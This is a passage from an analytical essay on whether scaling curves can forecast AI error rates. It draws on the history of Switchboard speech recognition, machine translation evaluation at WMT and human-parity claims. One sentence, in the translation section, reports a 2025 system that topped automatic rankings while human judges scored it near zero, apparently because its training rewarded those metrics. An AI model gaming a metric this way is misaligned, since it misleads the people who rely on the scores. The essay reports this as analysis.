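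They fitted the formula to smaller models and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible curve, with extra constants that let its slope change, missed by 2.5 points. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the forecast missed by 2.6 points, or 6.2% of the accuracy. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 42%, so this result is weak evidence about forecasting error rates near 1%.

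The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained their models with one recipe, kept the ratio of data to model size fixed, and left out results close to random guessing. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different data. The history of a research field is more like the Lourie study, since laboratories keep changing their data and methods.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend a model's past accuracy scores instead of fitting a formula to them. The network's forecasts on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. This approach avoids a formula's assumptions, but it provides no floor or exponent for an analyst to inspect.

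The closest work to factual error is *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which studied invented references by evaluating 38 language models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve that depended on model size and on how common the topic was in the training data. These two variables explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within a single family. A forecast based on one developer's models may therefore be more precise than one for the whole field. Models may also need to be much larger to answer questions on obscure topics as accurately as questions on common ones.

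Increasing model size helps much less with the questions about made-up software packages in *Refusing the Impossible*, where even the largest models invented details on 85% of prompts. If a test mixes such questions with others on which models are improving, its overall error rate will seem to approach a floor. That floor would change with the mix of questions.

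## Do the models fit the history of speech recognition?

Switchboard is a collection of American telephone calls, first described in 1992, in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. Speech researchers have measured their systems on it ever since. Most published results use the test set from an evaluation NIST ran in 2000. Its Switchboard part contains 2.1 hours of speech by 40 people, about 21,400 words. The other part, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives, which are harder to transcribe.

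On the Switchboard part, a Cambridge University system had a word error rate of 19.3% in 2000. IBM reached 8.0% in May 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues). *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.6%. Microsoft's 2016 system then set a record of 5.8%, according to the February 2017 revision of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017, according to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), and Microsoft reached 5.1% by August, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske,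 Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported 4.3% for IBM, which was still the best published result in 2022.

| Period | Word error rate | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to May 2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 6% |
| May 2015 to August 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 18% |
| August 2017 to 2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 4% |

Neither an exponential nor a power law can speed up in the middle as this series did.

### The early figures come from other tests

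IBM's account of its own progress also includes two earlier results, 43% in 1995 and 15.2% in 2004, but neither comes from the 2000 test set. An analyst who fitted curves to them and checked the forecasts against later results would be mixing results from different tests.

Lippmann (1997) reported the 43% in a comparison of human listeners with machines, before that test set existed. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) confirms the 15.2%, but on calls from a 2004 evaluation. The same system scored 16.1% on calls from the 2003 evaluation and 13.0% on a set used during development. *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Saon, 2017) plots IBM's progress on the 2000 test set and marks 1995 and 2004 as exceptions.

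This mismatch greatly affects forecasts. An exponential through 43% and 15.2% reaches 2.1% in 2021. If the 2004 figure is 13.0% instead of 15.2%, the forecast falls to 1.4%, and if it is 16.1%, the forecast rises to 2.5%.

### What an analyst in 2004 would have forecast

The two early points still show how the curves behave over a long period. The exponential through them falls by 11% a year. The power law also needs a start date. Starting it in 1992, the year of the first paper on Switchboard, gives a growth exponent of 0.75. Starting it in 1985 raises the exponent to 1.62, outside the usual range of zero to one.

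| Method | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.3% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Power law starting in 1992 | 9.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| Power law starting in 1985 | 7.3% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| No change after 2004 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Actual result, 2000 test set | 8.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Actual result, 2004 test set | – | 7.7% | 5.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because IBM measured the 15.2% on the 2004 test set. By that standard the exponential forecasts were far too low, at less than half the actual rate in both 2017 and 2021. They extended the pace of 1995–2004, but part of that progress came from a large, one-time increase in data. IBM trained its 2004 system on 2,100 hours of speech, about ten times as much as before. The extra data and better methods cut the error rate on the 2003 calls to 16.1%, from 20.4% for the best system a year earlier.

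The power law starting in 1992 was 14% too high in 2017 and 51% too high in 2021. The one starting in 1985 was 15% too low in 2017 and almost exactly right in 2021. That match was luck, because any of these curves passes exactly through two points, so the analyst could not have used the data to choose 1985 over 1992.

The 1985 curve also missed the "mid-2000s plateau of around 15%" that Xiong and colleagues described in 2017. If the record was still near that level in 2010, every curve was too low that year, with the exponential at 7.6%, the 1985 power law at 9.7% and the 1992 power law at 11.2%. An analyst who in 2010 fitted a curve with an error floor would probably have put the floor near 15%, more than three times the rate that IBM reached eleven years later.

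Using only the 2004 test set avoids the mismatch but leaves three results: 15.2% in 2004, 7.7% in 2017 and 5.2% in 2021. An exponential curve through the first two results gives a forecast of 6.2% for 2021. The power law gives 6.7% if it starts in 1992 and 6.6% if it starts in 1985. All three forecasts are 20–30% too high, but they are closer than a forecast of no change, which is 48% too high. The start date matters little here because the forecast covers only four years.

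### What the curves missed

The plateau ended when researchers replaced the main statistical component of their recognisers with deep neural networks. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, made this change in a simple recogniser that processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. Its word error rate on part of the 2003 calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Error rates on the 2004 test set fell by an average of about 5% a year between 2004 and 2017, and at that pace a reduction of this size would take seven or eight years.

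The record did not fall at once, because 18.5% was still worse than the 16.1% that IBM's system had scored on the full set of 2003 calls. That system passed each recording through several recognisers, each adapting to the previous one's output. Its first pass had an error rate of 28.0%, close to the rate Seide and colleagues started from. Neural networks initially let many laboratories match the old record with simpler systems, and by 2015 several had reached 12–14% on the 2000 test set. The record fell sharply once IBM and Microsoft combined several networks and added neural language models, which predict likely sequences of words.

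More transcribed speech does not explain the improvement. IBM trained on 2,100 hours of speech in 2004, 1,975 hours in 2015 and about 2,000 hours in 2021. Tüske and colleagues also trained a system on only 300 hours, and its error rate was 5.0%, slightly below Microsoft's 2017 record with 2,000 hours. A scaling law based on hours of transcribed speech would therefore have predicted almost no progress after 2004.

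Bastani and Chen's model describes this history better than a single curve does, because its constant term can fall when developers change the method. But the model doesn't predict when the method will change or how much the change will help, so it could not have improved the forecast in 2004.

A forecast based on the years of rapid progress is instead too low. If the error rate had kept falling by 18% a year after August 2017, it would have reached 2.3% four years later. The actual rate was 4.3%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. A power law that starts in 1992 and passes through the results of May 2015 and August 2017 has an exponent of about 5 and forecasts 2.5%. Starting the power law in 2011, when neural networks arrived, lowers the exponent to 1.1 and raises the forecast to 3.0%, which is better but still much too low.

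### When did machines match people?

"Extrapolating from historical trends", Saon, Kuo and colleagues forecast in 2015 that machines would match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. They put the human error rate at about 4%, half their system's 8.0%. At the average pace since 2000, halving the error rate would have taken about 12 years.

Only 17 months later, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity, but it used a different human error rate for the comparison. Xiong and colleagues had traced the 4% figure through Lippmann's article to a "personal communication" and decided to measure human accuracy themselves. They added the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription company without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it.

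IBM repeated the measurement with a slower process. Three transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth then checked their work. After checking, their error rates on Switchboard were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%. The table gives the lowest of the three.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
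| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's system beat the company's transcription contractor on Switchboard by 0.1 percentage points, or about 20 words, a difference that is not statistically significant. But IBM found that neither company's system had yet matched its own best transcriber on Switchboard, and that both made at least 50% more errors than that transcriber on CallHome. IBM (2017) said that finding a standard measure of human parity was "more complex than it seems". Microsoft's second system then matched the IBM transcriber's 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that human performance varies with effort.

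Speech recognition therefore reached human parity on Switchboard in 2016 or 2017, depending on which transcribers set the human error rate. Measured against the older figure of 4%, it had still not reached parity by 2021. On CallHome, IBM's system did not match IBM's best transcriber until 2021. A forecast of when machines will match people needs a fixed human error rate as well as a good model of how machine error declines.

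The Switchboard comparison also favours the machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. According to IBM's 2017 paper, the company's models are very good at memorising the speech patterns of speakers they were trained on.

Transcripts with the same word error rate can differ in how serious their mistakes are. In Microsoft's 2016 comparison, the machine's most common substitution was to write "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on, when the speaker had only hesitated. These mistakes added about 0.2 percentage points to its error rate and would rarely change a fact. IBM's best human transcript of CallHome left out "not" 13 times and added it 10 times. Some of these may be harmless differences, such as "isn't" and "is not", but a real error reverses the meaning of a sentence.

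### How corrected transcripts changed the record

Tüske and colleagues wrote that their 4.3% was "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". A year later the same output scored 2.3%.

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022, *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*) suspected that many of the remaining errors were mistakes in the reference transcripts. They hired a professional linguist to check these transcripts against the recordings. The linguist could also consult transcripts from four human transcription services, but not machine output, so that the corrections would not favour one recogniser.

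Most of the linguist's corrections restored contractions that the speaker had used, rather than fixing misheard words. A program that prepared the original reference had split every contraction into separate words, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. A recogniser could then be marked right or wrong twice for one spoken word.

Faria and colleagues then changed the scoring rules to accept either form of a contraction, ignore hesitations, and no longer penalise a system for leaving out acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". They applied the new rules to IBM's 2021 research system, the early 2022 versions of four commercial services, and a baseline built with Kaldi, a free speech recognition toolkit.

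| System | Original transcripts | Corrected transcripts | Corrected transcripts and new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system | 4.39% | 2.72% | 2.30% |
| Microsoft | 7.95% | 6.08% | 4.50% |
| Amazon | 8.05% | 5.65% | 5.01% |
| Kaldi baseline | 9.92% | 8.15% | 6.43% |
| Google | 10.86% | 8.65% | 6.42% |
| IBM commercial service (older model) | 12.20% | 10.42% | 9.67% |

The corrected transcripts alone lowered the error rate of IBM's research system by 38%, and the new rules lowered it by another 15%. The rules also affected the ranking. Google's service never transcribes hesitations or acknowledgements, and it had been penalized for omitting them. Its error rate was almost a point higher than the Kaldi baseline's before the changes and the same afterwards.

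Two careful human services had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84% under the new rules, so IBM's system made about half as many errors as the better of the two. Two other human services had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%, but they did not label the speakers, and the scoring may have merged overlapping speech incorrectly.

IBM's system had three advantages over the human services. Someone had already segmented the audio for it by marking where each stretch of speech began and ended. Its developers had tuned its settings on this test set, and most of the speakers were in its training data. Faria and colleagues tested the commercial services with and without segmentation, so the effect of the first advantage can be estimated. Google gained the most, with its error rate falling from 6.42% to 5.09%. If segmentation reduced the IBM system's error rate by the same proportion, its rate without segmentation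 would have been about 2.9%, still well below the human rates. The other two advantages are harder to estimate, so the result does not show that the system would beat people on calls between speakers it had not been trained on.

People also make different mistakes from machines. They tend to skip words that add little, such as a stuttered "I", and word error rate counts each omission as a mistake. Faria and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct. Precision is the more important measure for factual accuracy. The two careful human services scored 97.3% and 97.5%, IBM's research system 98.1%, and Microsoft's commercial service 96.4% without the segmentation. Microsoft's service fell between the two human services by word error rate, but a larger share of the words it wrote were wrong.

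### Did progress slow after 2017?

The corrections lowered the error rates of all six systems by similar amounts, between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points, even though the worst system made almost three times as many errors as the best. Reference errors therefore add a roughly constant amount to every result. They hardly affect a comparison of 43% with 15%, but they hide much of an improvement from 5% to 4%.

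If the original transcripts added 1.7 points to each record, the 2017 record would be 3.4% instead of 5.1%, and the 2021 record 2.6% instead of 4.3%. The average decline between them would then be 6.5% a year instead of 4%. This is only an estimate, because nobody rescored the 2017 system.

IBM's results on other sets of calls also suggest that the Switchboard part understates recent progress. The table compares IBM's best systems at the end of 2017 and in 2021, using the original transcripts.

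| Test set | 2017 | 2021 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, Switchboard part | 5.1% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 2000, CallHome part | 9.9% | 6.8% | 9% |
| 2002 | 8.2% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 2004 | 7.7% | 5.2% | 9% |

IBM's results improved more on the 2002 and 2004 sets than on the Switchboard part, the opposite of what we would expect if IBM had merely become better at that one test. Progress on the 2004 set was even faster than the 5% a year between 2004 and 2017. A curve fitted only to the Switchboard records would have wrongly suggested that the technology was slowing down, when that one test was just running out of room for improvement.

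### The same recogniser on harder speech

Improvement on one set of recordings is a poor guide to the error rate on another. Tüske and colleagues' system had an error rate of 4.3% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, but 9.0% on the hardest part of a 2001 evaluation, which also consists of telephone calls. Error rates on the 2004 set had been falling by 9% a year. At that rate, going from 9.0% to 4.3% would take about eight years.

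The way people talk has a similar effect. Lippmann describes an experiment from the 1990s in which people held a conversation and later read its transcript aloud. The recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading. The microphone also matters. On business news read aloud in an office, the error rate of one of the best recognisers of the time rose from 6.6% with a microphone close to the mouth to about 24% with a cheap one further away. With a majority vote among three human listeners, the error rate on the same recordings stayed below 1%.

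Researchers have tended to move to harder speech once they do well on an easier kind, so the field's headline error rate sometimes jumps back up. Between the late 1980s and 1991, error rates on a test of read sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary fell from about 20% to 3.6%. Early error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations, were then near 67%, even though the recogniser was among the best on read newspaper text. A curve fitted to the read-sentence results would have been useless for predicting error rates on Switchboard.

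In the 2026 figures from *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, the best systems still make far fewer mistakes on read speech than on spontaneous speech. The record error rate on Switchboard is just below the 5–12% range for spontaneous speech, so it was never typical of conversation in general.

Error rates are far higher when people mix languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested speech recognisers and audio language models on speech that switches between English and Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Eight of the systems got 33–46% of the English words wrong, about the same as IBM's recogniser on Switchboard in 1995. They got at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words wrong. The systems included compact models such as Parakeet and Whisper, so the results do not show what the largest models of 2026 can do.

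The first word after a speaker switched to Yoruba was wrong 95–100% of the time, compared with 40–53% after a switch to English. The overall error rate was about 42% in mostly English sentences and 83% in mostly Yoruba ones. A clinic in Lagos could therefore see its error rate double because its patients spoke more Yoruba, even if the software stayed the same.

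## Do the models fit the history of machine translation?

Translation is the hardest of the three tasks to fit because scorers can't simply count every difference from a reference as an error, the way they do in speech recognition. Two good translations may share few words. Fitting a growth curve requires a count of errors, but for most of the field's history researchers published a measure of similarity instead.

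### Why BLEU is not an error rate

That measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of four percentages, which are the shares of the output's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It is reduced if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take this medicine with milk", and two systems translate the original sentence.

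| Translation | Matching runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU | Meaning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should now take this medicine with milk | 8/9, 6/8, 4/7, 2/6 | 60 | 1 |
| Patients should avoid milk when taking this medicine | 4/8, 1/7, 0/6, 0/5 | 0 | 0 |

The translation that reverses the instruction gets a BLEU score of 60, while the correct one gets 0. Such mismatches partly cancel out over a whole test set, but subtracting BLEU from 100 still doesn't give an error rate, because a flawless translation can score far below 100.

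*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic measures such as BLEU with the judgements of professional translators. For English to German, the average rank correlation was 0.64 when only machine translations were compared. It fell to 0.12 when human translations were included, because the professionals clearly preferred the human translations but the automatic measures often did not score them higher.

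Researchers have since moved to scoring translations with neural networks trained on human ratings. The subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) includes the words "Stop Using BLEU". According to *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere, two of the leading neural metrics no longer track human judgement well. Cohere used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge instead. A series scored this way would need the same judge every year.

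Developers can also train a system to score well on automatic measures without translating well. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such gaps arose because the system's training had rewarded high scores on similar measures.

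### Counting and weighting errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. They work through the translation in segments, usually a sentence or a short paragraph each. In the version Freitag and colleagues proposed, the penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. A segment with one major and two minor errors gets 7 points. Its final score is the average over the raters.

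The weights are a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it separated the systems well and gave stable rankings. The total is also a poor measure of failure intensity, since 5 points can come from one lost negation or five clumsy phrases. The number of major errors per 1,000 source words is better because it divides a count of failures by a measure of exposure. Most major errors are errors of meaning. Based on the published shares, accuracy problems such as mistranslations and omissions made up about 83% of major errors in English-to-German translation and 77% in Chinese-to-English.

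Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to news translations from 2020. They published points per segment, and dividing the points for major errors by five gives an approximate count of those errors.

| 2020 news translations | MQM points per segment | Major errors per 100 segments |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human | 0.75 | 4 |
| English to German, best machine | 2.02 | 19 |
| Chinese to English, best human | 3.43 | 54 |
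| Chinese to English, best machine | 5.03 | 85 |

The forecast depends on how errors are weighted. From English to German, the best machine had 2.7 times the human's total error points, with 4.3 times as many major errors and 2.1 times the points for minor ones. If machine errors fell by 10% a year, the machine would match the human in 9 years on total points, 14 years on major errors and 7 years on minor ones.

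Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) puts agreement between pairs of MQM raters at about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the 2020 Chinese data, the strictest of the six raters gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, a wider gap than the one between the best machine and the best human translator. These differences matter little within one year, because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents. Between years, score changes caused by a new panel of raters could look like progress or decline.

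### Why the yearly scores do not join up

The obvious source for a time series is WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers have run evaluations since 2006 but have changed the scoring several times.

| Year | How WMT's judges scored translations |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Accuracy and fluency on five-point scales |
| 2008–2016 | Ranking the competing translations |
| From 2017 | A score from 0 to 100, mainly for accuracy |
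| 2025 | Marking errors, then a score from 0 to 100; MQM for two language pairs |
| 2026 | Contrastive evaluation, in which judges compare translations |

The results up to 2016 rank systems without counting their mistakes, so they contain no error rate. The later scores out of 100 are overall impressions, so a score of 90 does not mean a 10% error rate. The organisers withhold the 2021 scores because WMT found bugs in them.

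English to German is the most promising pair, because professionals scored it with MQM in 2020, 2021 and 2022. But the texts changed from news in 2020 to news and TED talks in 2021 (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021, *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*), and then to news, social media, online shopping and customer chat in 2022. In 2025 the pair received only automatic scores. Chinese to English, the other pair in the 2020 study, was not in the 2025 evaluation.

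The unit of measurement also changed, because MQM points are counted per segment and by 2025 an English segment averaged about 110 words. A system that makes one major error every 100 words scores 1.5 points per segment if segments have 30 words and 5.5 points if they have 110. An analyst who put both scores in one series would wrongly report that the system's errors had more than tripled.

The definition of a "major" error also changed. Freitag and colleagues used the label for actual translation or grammatical errors, as opposed to small imperfections. WMT (2025) reserved it for errors that affect meaning or usability, so a grammatical error that left the meaning clear could drop from major to minor.

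The organisers also deliberately made the 2025 test harder. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate, and in English they chose opinion pieces over plain news reports. People then judged the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. The speech texts were automatic transcripts, so the systems had to translate text that already contained transcription errors. The best English-to-Estonian system scored 97 on fiction and 71 on speech.

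The 2025 findings include error counts, which can be turned into a rough failure intensity. Averaged over all the versions judged, translations from English had about 9 major errors per 1,000 words in Czech, 15 in Icelandic and 3 in Ukrainian. The Ukrainian figure may be low partly because the judges spent only 23 seconds on each segment, compared with 79 for the Czech judges.

The 2026 results don't continue the earlier series. WMT (2026) announced that ignoring an instruction, such as to use a formal tone, would count as a translation error, and that many language pairs would have no human translation for comparison. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". *North Small Translate* describes WMT24++, an extended version of the 2024 test, as significantly easier than the 2026 test and "mostly 'solved'".

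There is therefore no series of comparable error rates to fit with an exponential, a power law or a floor. The closest substitute is the ratio of machine to human errors in the same year, which removes much of the effect of test difficulty, rater strictness and segment length.

| Year and language pair | Best human, MQM points | Best machine, MQM points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English to German | 0.75 | 2.02 | 2.7 |
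| 2020, Chinese to English | 3.43 | 5.03 | 1.5 |
| 2025, Japanese to Chinese | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 2025, English to Korean | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The ratios are consistent with machines catching up to human translators, but no language pair appears in both years. The ratios also depend on which human translation is used for comparison. The 2020 test had three human translations into German, and the best machine's ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.4 when the machine is compared with the weakest of them, a deliberately free paraphrase. Similarly, the date when speech recognition reached human parity depended on which transcribers set the standard.

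One panel could still build a proper series by rescoring old and new systems on the same texts. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English, so ranking ten English-to-German systems would take about 9,500. Recent models may have seen the old test texts in training, so the panel would need new texts, and someone would have to run the old systems on them.

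### Claims of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used the WMT test from 2017. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences out of context, and Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations.

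Two groups replied within the year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translation and a human one, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. They collected about 200 judgements of accuracy in each condition.

| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
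| Whole articles | 37% | 52% | 11% |

Judges showed a statistically significant preference for the human translations when they judged whole articles, but not when they judged single sentences. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or agency two different names, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

Toral and colleagues checked which language the test sentences were originally written in. About half had been written in English and then translated into Chinese, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine translations. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. The two groups then worked together on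 a further study. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations.

The choice of judges can reverse a result. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English evaluation, crowd workers ranked a professional translation below all eight machine translations, while professionals using MQM ranked it above all eight.

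More careful judging doesn't always lead to the same verdict. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) rejected most of the claims made at WMT in 2019, but not the one of parity from English to German. A year later, on different texts, the MQM raters found a wide gap between human and machine translation for that pair.

By 2025 the evidence for parity was much stronger. Kocmi and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 16 language pairs. The judges saw whole documents, and all the texts were originally written in the source language, which answers two of the main objections from 2018. Professionals produced the human translations, but these had not gone through the revision that a sworn or published translation receives. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-marked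 40 documents and again put Gemini ahead of the human translation. The researcher also found invented words that the official judges had missed and correct passages that they had marked as wrong.

### The time-to-edit forecast

The best-known forecast in the field is based on editing time rather than error counts. Translated, a translation company in Rome, measures the seconds per word that professionals spend checking and correcting machine output. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023, according to The Next Web (2023). Checking a colleague's finished translation takes about one second per word. Translated (2022) extended the trend in a straight line to that level and called the point where it gets there the "singularity" in translation.

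Press reports differed slightly on the date. The Next Web put the event about five years away, MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* about six, and Futurism within seven. Together, these estimates point to roughly 2028 or 2029.

Translated had far more data than any academic study, with over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* explains that the trend comes from a selected part of these edits, covering six well-resourced languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The company left out work for large customers and any sentence that took more than 10 seconds per word. The translation engine also changed during the period, from Google's statistical system to its neural one and then to Translated's own ModernMT. Translated sells machine-assisted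 translation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company called the trend "surprisingly linear", but a straight line and a gentle curve look much alike over eight years. Four curves pass through the two published values, which are placed here at the start of 2015 and the start of 2023.

| Curve | Seconds per word, start of 2019 | Seconds per word, end of 2026 | Reaches one second |
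|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2028 |
| Exponential | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2032 |
| Exponential plus a one-second floor | 2.6 | 1.6 | Never; within 0.1 seconds in 2043 |
| Power law starting in 2011, when the company adopted the measure | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2057 |

Nobody outside the company can test how well the line fits compared with the others without its yearly figures. The line can't continue for long, since it reaches zero in 2033 and an editor needs time to read even a perfect translation. The curve with a floor better matches the company's description, which treats one second as the time needed for checking, so the floor would reflect reading time rather than errors.

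Translated explains the straight line by saying that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, while computing power, data and algorithmic improvements have also grown exponentially. If so, the forecast depends on that growth continuing, as does a forecast based on a scaling law.

Time to edit is also only a loose measure of factual accuracy. An editor can restore a missing "not" in a moment but may spend a minute on a clumsy paragraph. The company also excludes sentences that needed no edits, so its figure doesn't reflect growth in their share. Suppose that share rises from 20% to 60%, with each such sentence taking one second per word to check, while the average for the rest falls from 3.5 to 2 seconds per word. The published figure falls by 43%, but the average over all sentences falls by 53%, from 3.0 to 1.4 seconds per word.

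Trade figures suggest that editing machine output ordinarily takes well over 2 seconds a word. Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* (2023) reports up to 7,000 words a day for translators who edit machine output, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for those who work without it. Over an eight-hour day, 7,000 words is about 4 seconds a word, though the day includes breaks and administration.

Translated seems not to have published any edit times since the forecast, so the forecast can't be checked directly. Okdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) still placed the event in 2030, four years ahead. It should have been only two years away by then if progress had followed the original straight line. This is weak evidence that progress has slowed, because the article may be repeating an old estimate.

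In the 2025 WMT results for Czech to German, however, the human translation scored 82.8 and eight machine systems scored higher, including Gemini at 90.7. By that measure, machines had caught up three years before the line's projected date, but a single annotator judged the whole language pair.

The company also gives a true failure intensity, about 50 linguistic errors per 1,000 words of machine output at the time of the forecast. Review by a top translator reduced this to about 10, and a second review to 5. The machine's error rate would have to fall fivefold to match text reviewed once, but a single value doesn't show how fast the rate is falling.

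### Languages at an earlier stage

The same system can be near the end of the curve in one language and near the beginning in another. The next table shows the scores out of 100 that human judges gave to translations from English in 2025. Different judges scored each language, so a system's score is best compared with the score for the human translation in the same row.

| Into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
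|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 79.6 | 87.1 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 70.3 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 1.7 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.8 |

Claude 4 beat the human translator in Serbian and scored little more than half as much in Icelandic. A shortage of training text does not explain every result. Gemini beat the human translator in Bhojpuri, a language spoken in India and Nepal, even though it was one of the two languages with the fewest resources in the test.

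Some of the lowest scores went to translations in the wrong language. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, and those asked for Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. In Maasai, even the human translation scored under 10, and agreement between judges was only 0.17, so the scores can't be used to measure how far the machines have to go. The judges marked fewer major errors per segment in Maasai (1.2) than in Bhojpuri (2.0), although the Maasai translations were largely unusable. A single mark probably often covered a whole passage, which would make error counts misleading where errors are most common.

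Averages over languages are also hard to compare from year to year, because the list of languages keeps growing. If a system scores 90 in each of nine languages and the organisers add a tenth in which it scores 10, its average drops to 82 even though the system has not changed. In 2026 WMT added Northern Sámi and two minority languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Fitting each language separately would avoid this problem, but a newly added language has only one data point.

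## Do the models fit the history of question answering?

Speech researchers have used Switchboard for more than thirty years, but question-answering researchers replace a test once systems do well on it. The history of question answering therefore consists of several short data series, each from a different test.

| Test | Year | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | Find the answer in a Wikipedia passage |
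| TriviaQA | 2017 | Answer trivia questions |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | Find the answer in a passage, or abstain if it is not there |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | Answer questions that people typed into Google |
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | Avoid repeating common misconceptions |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | Answer short factual questions that have one clear answer |
| AA-Omniscience | 2025 | Answer hard questions on 42 topics, with a penalty for wrong answers |

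*SimpleQA*, an online summary of OpenAI's announcement, says that by the time OpenAI released its replacement for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, leading models scored too high on those tests for the results to separate them.

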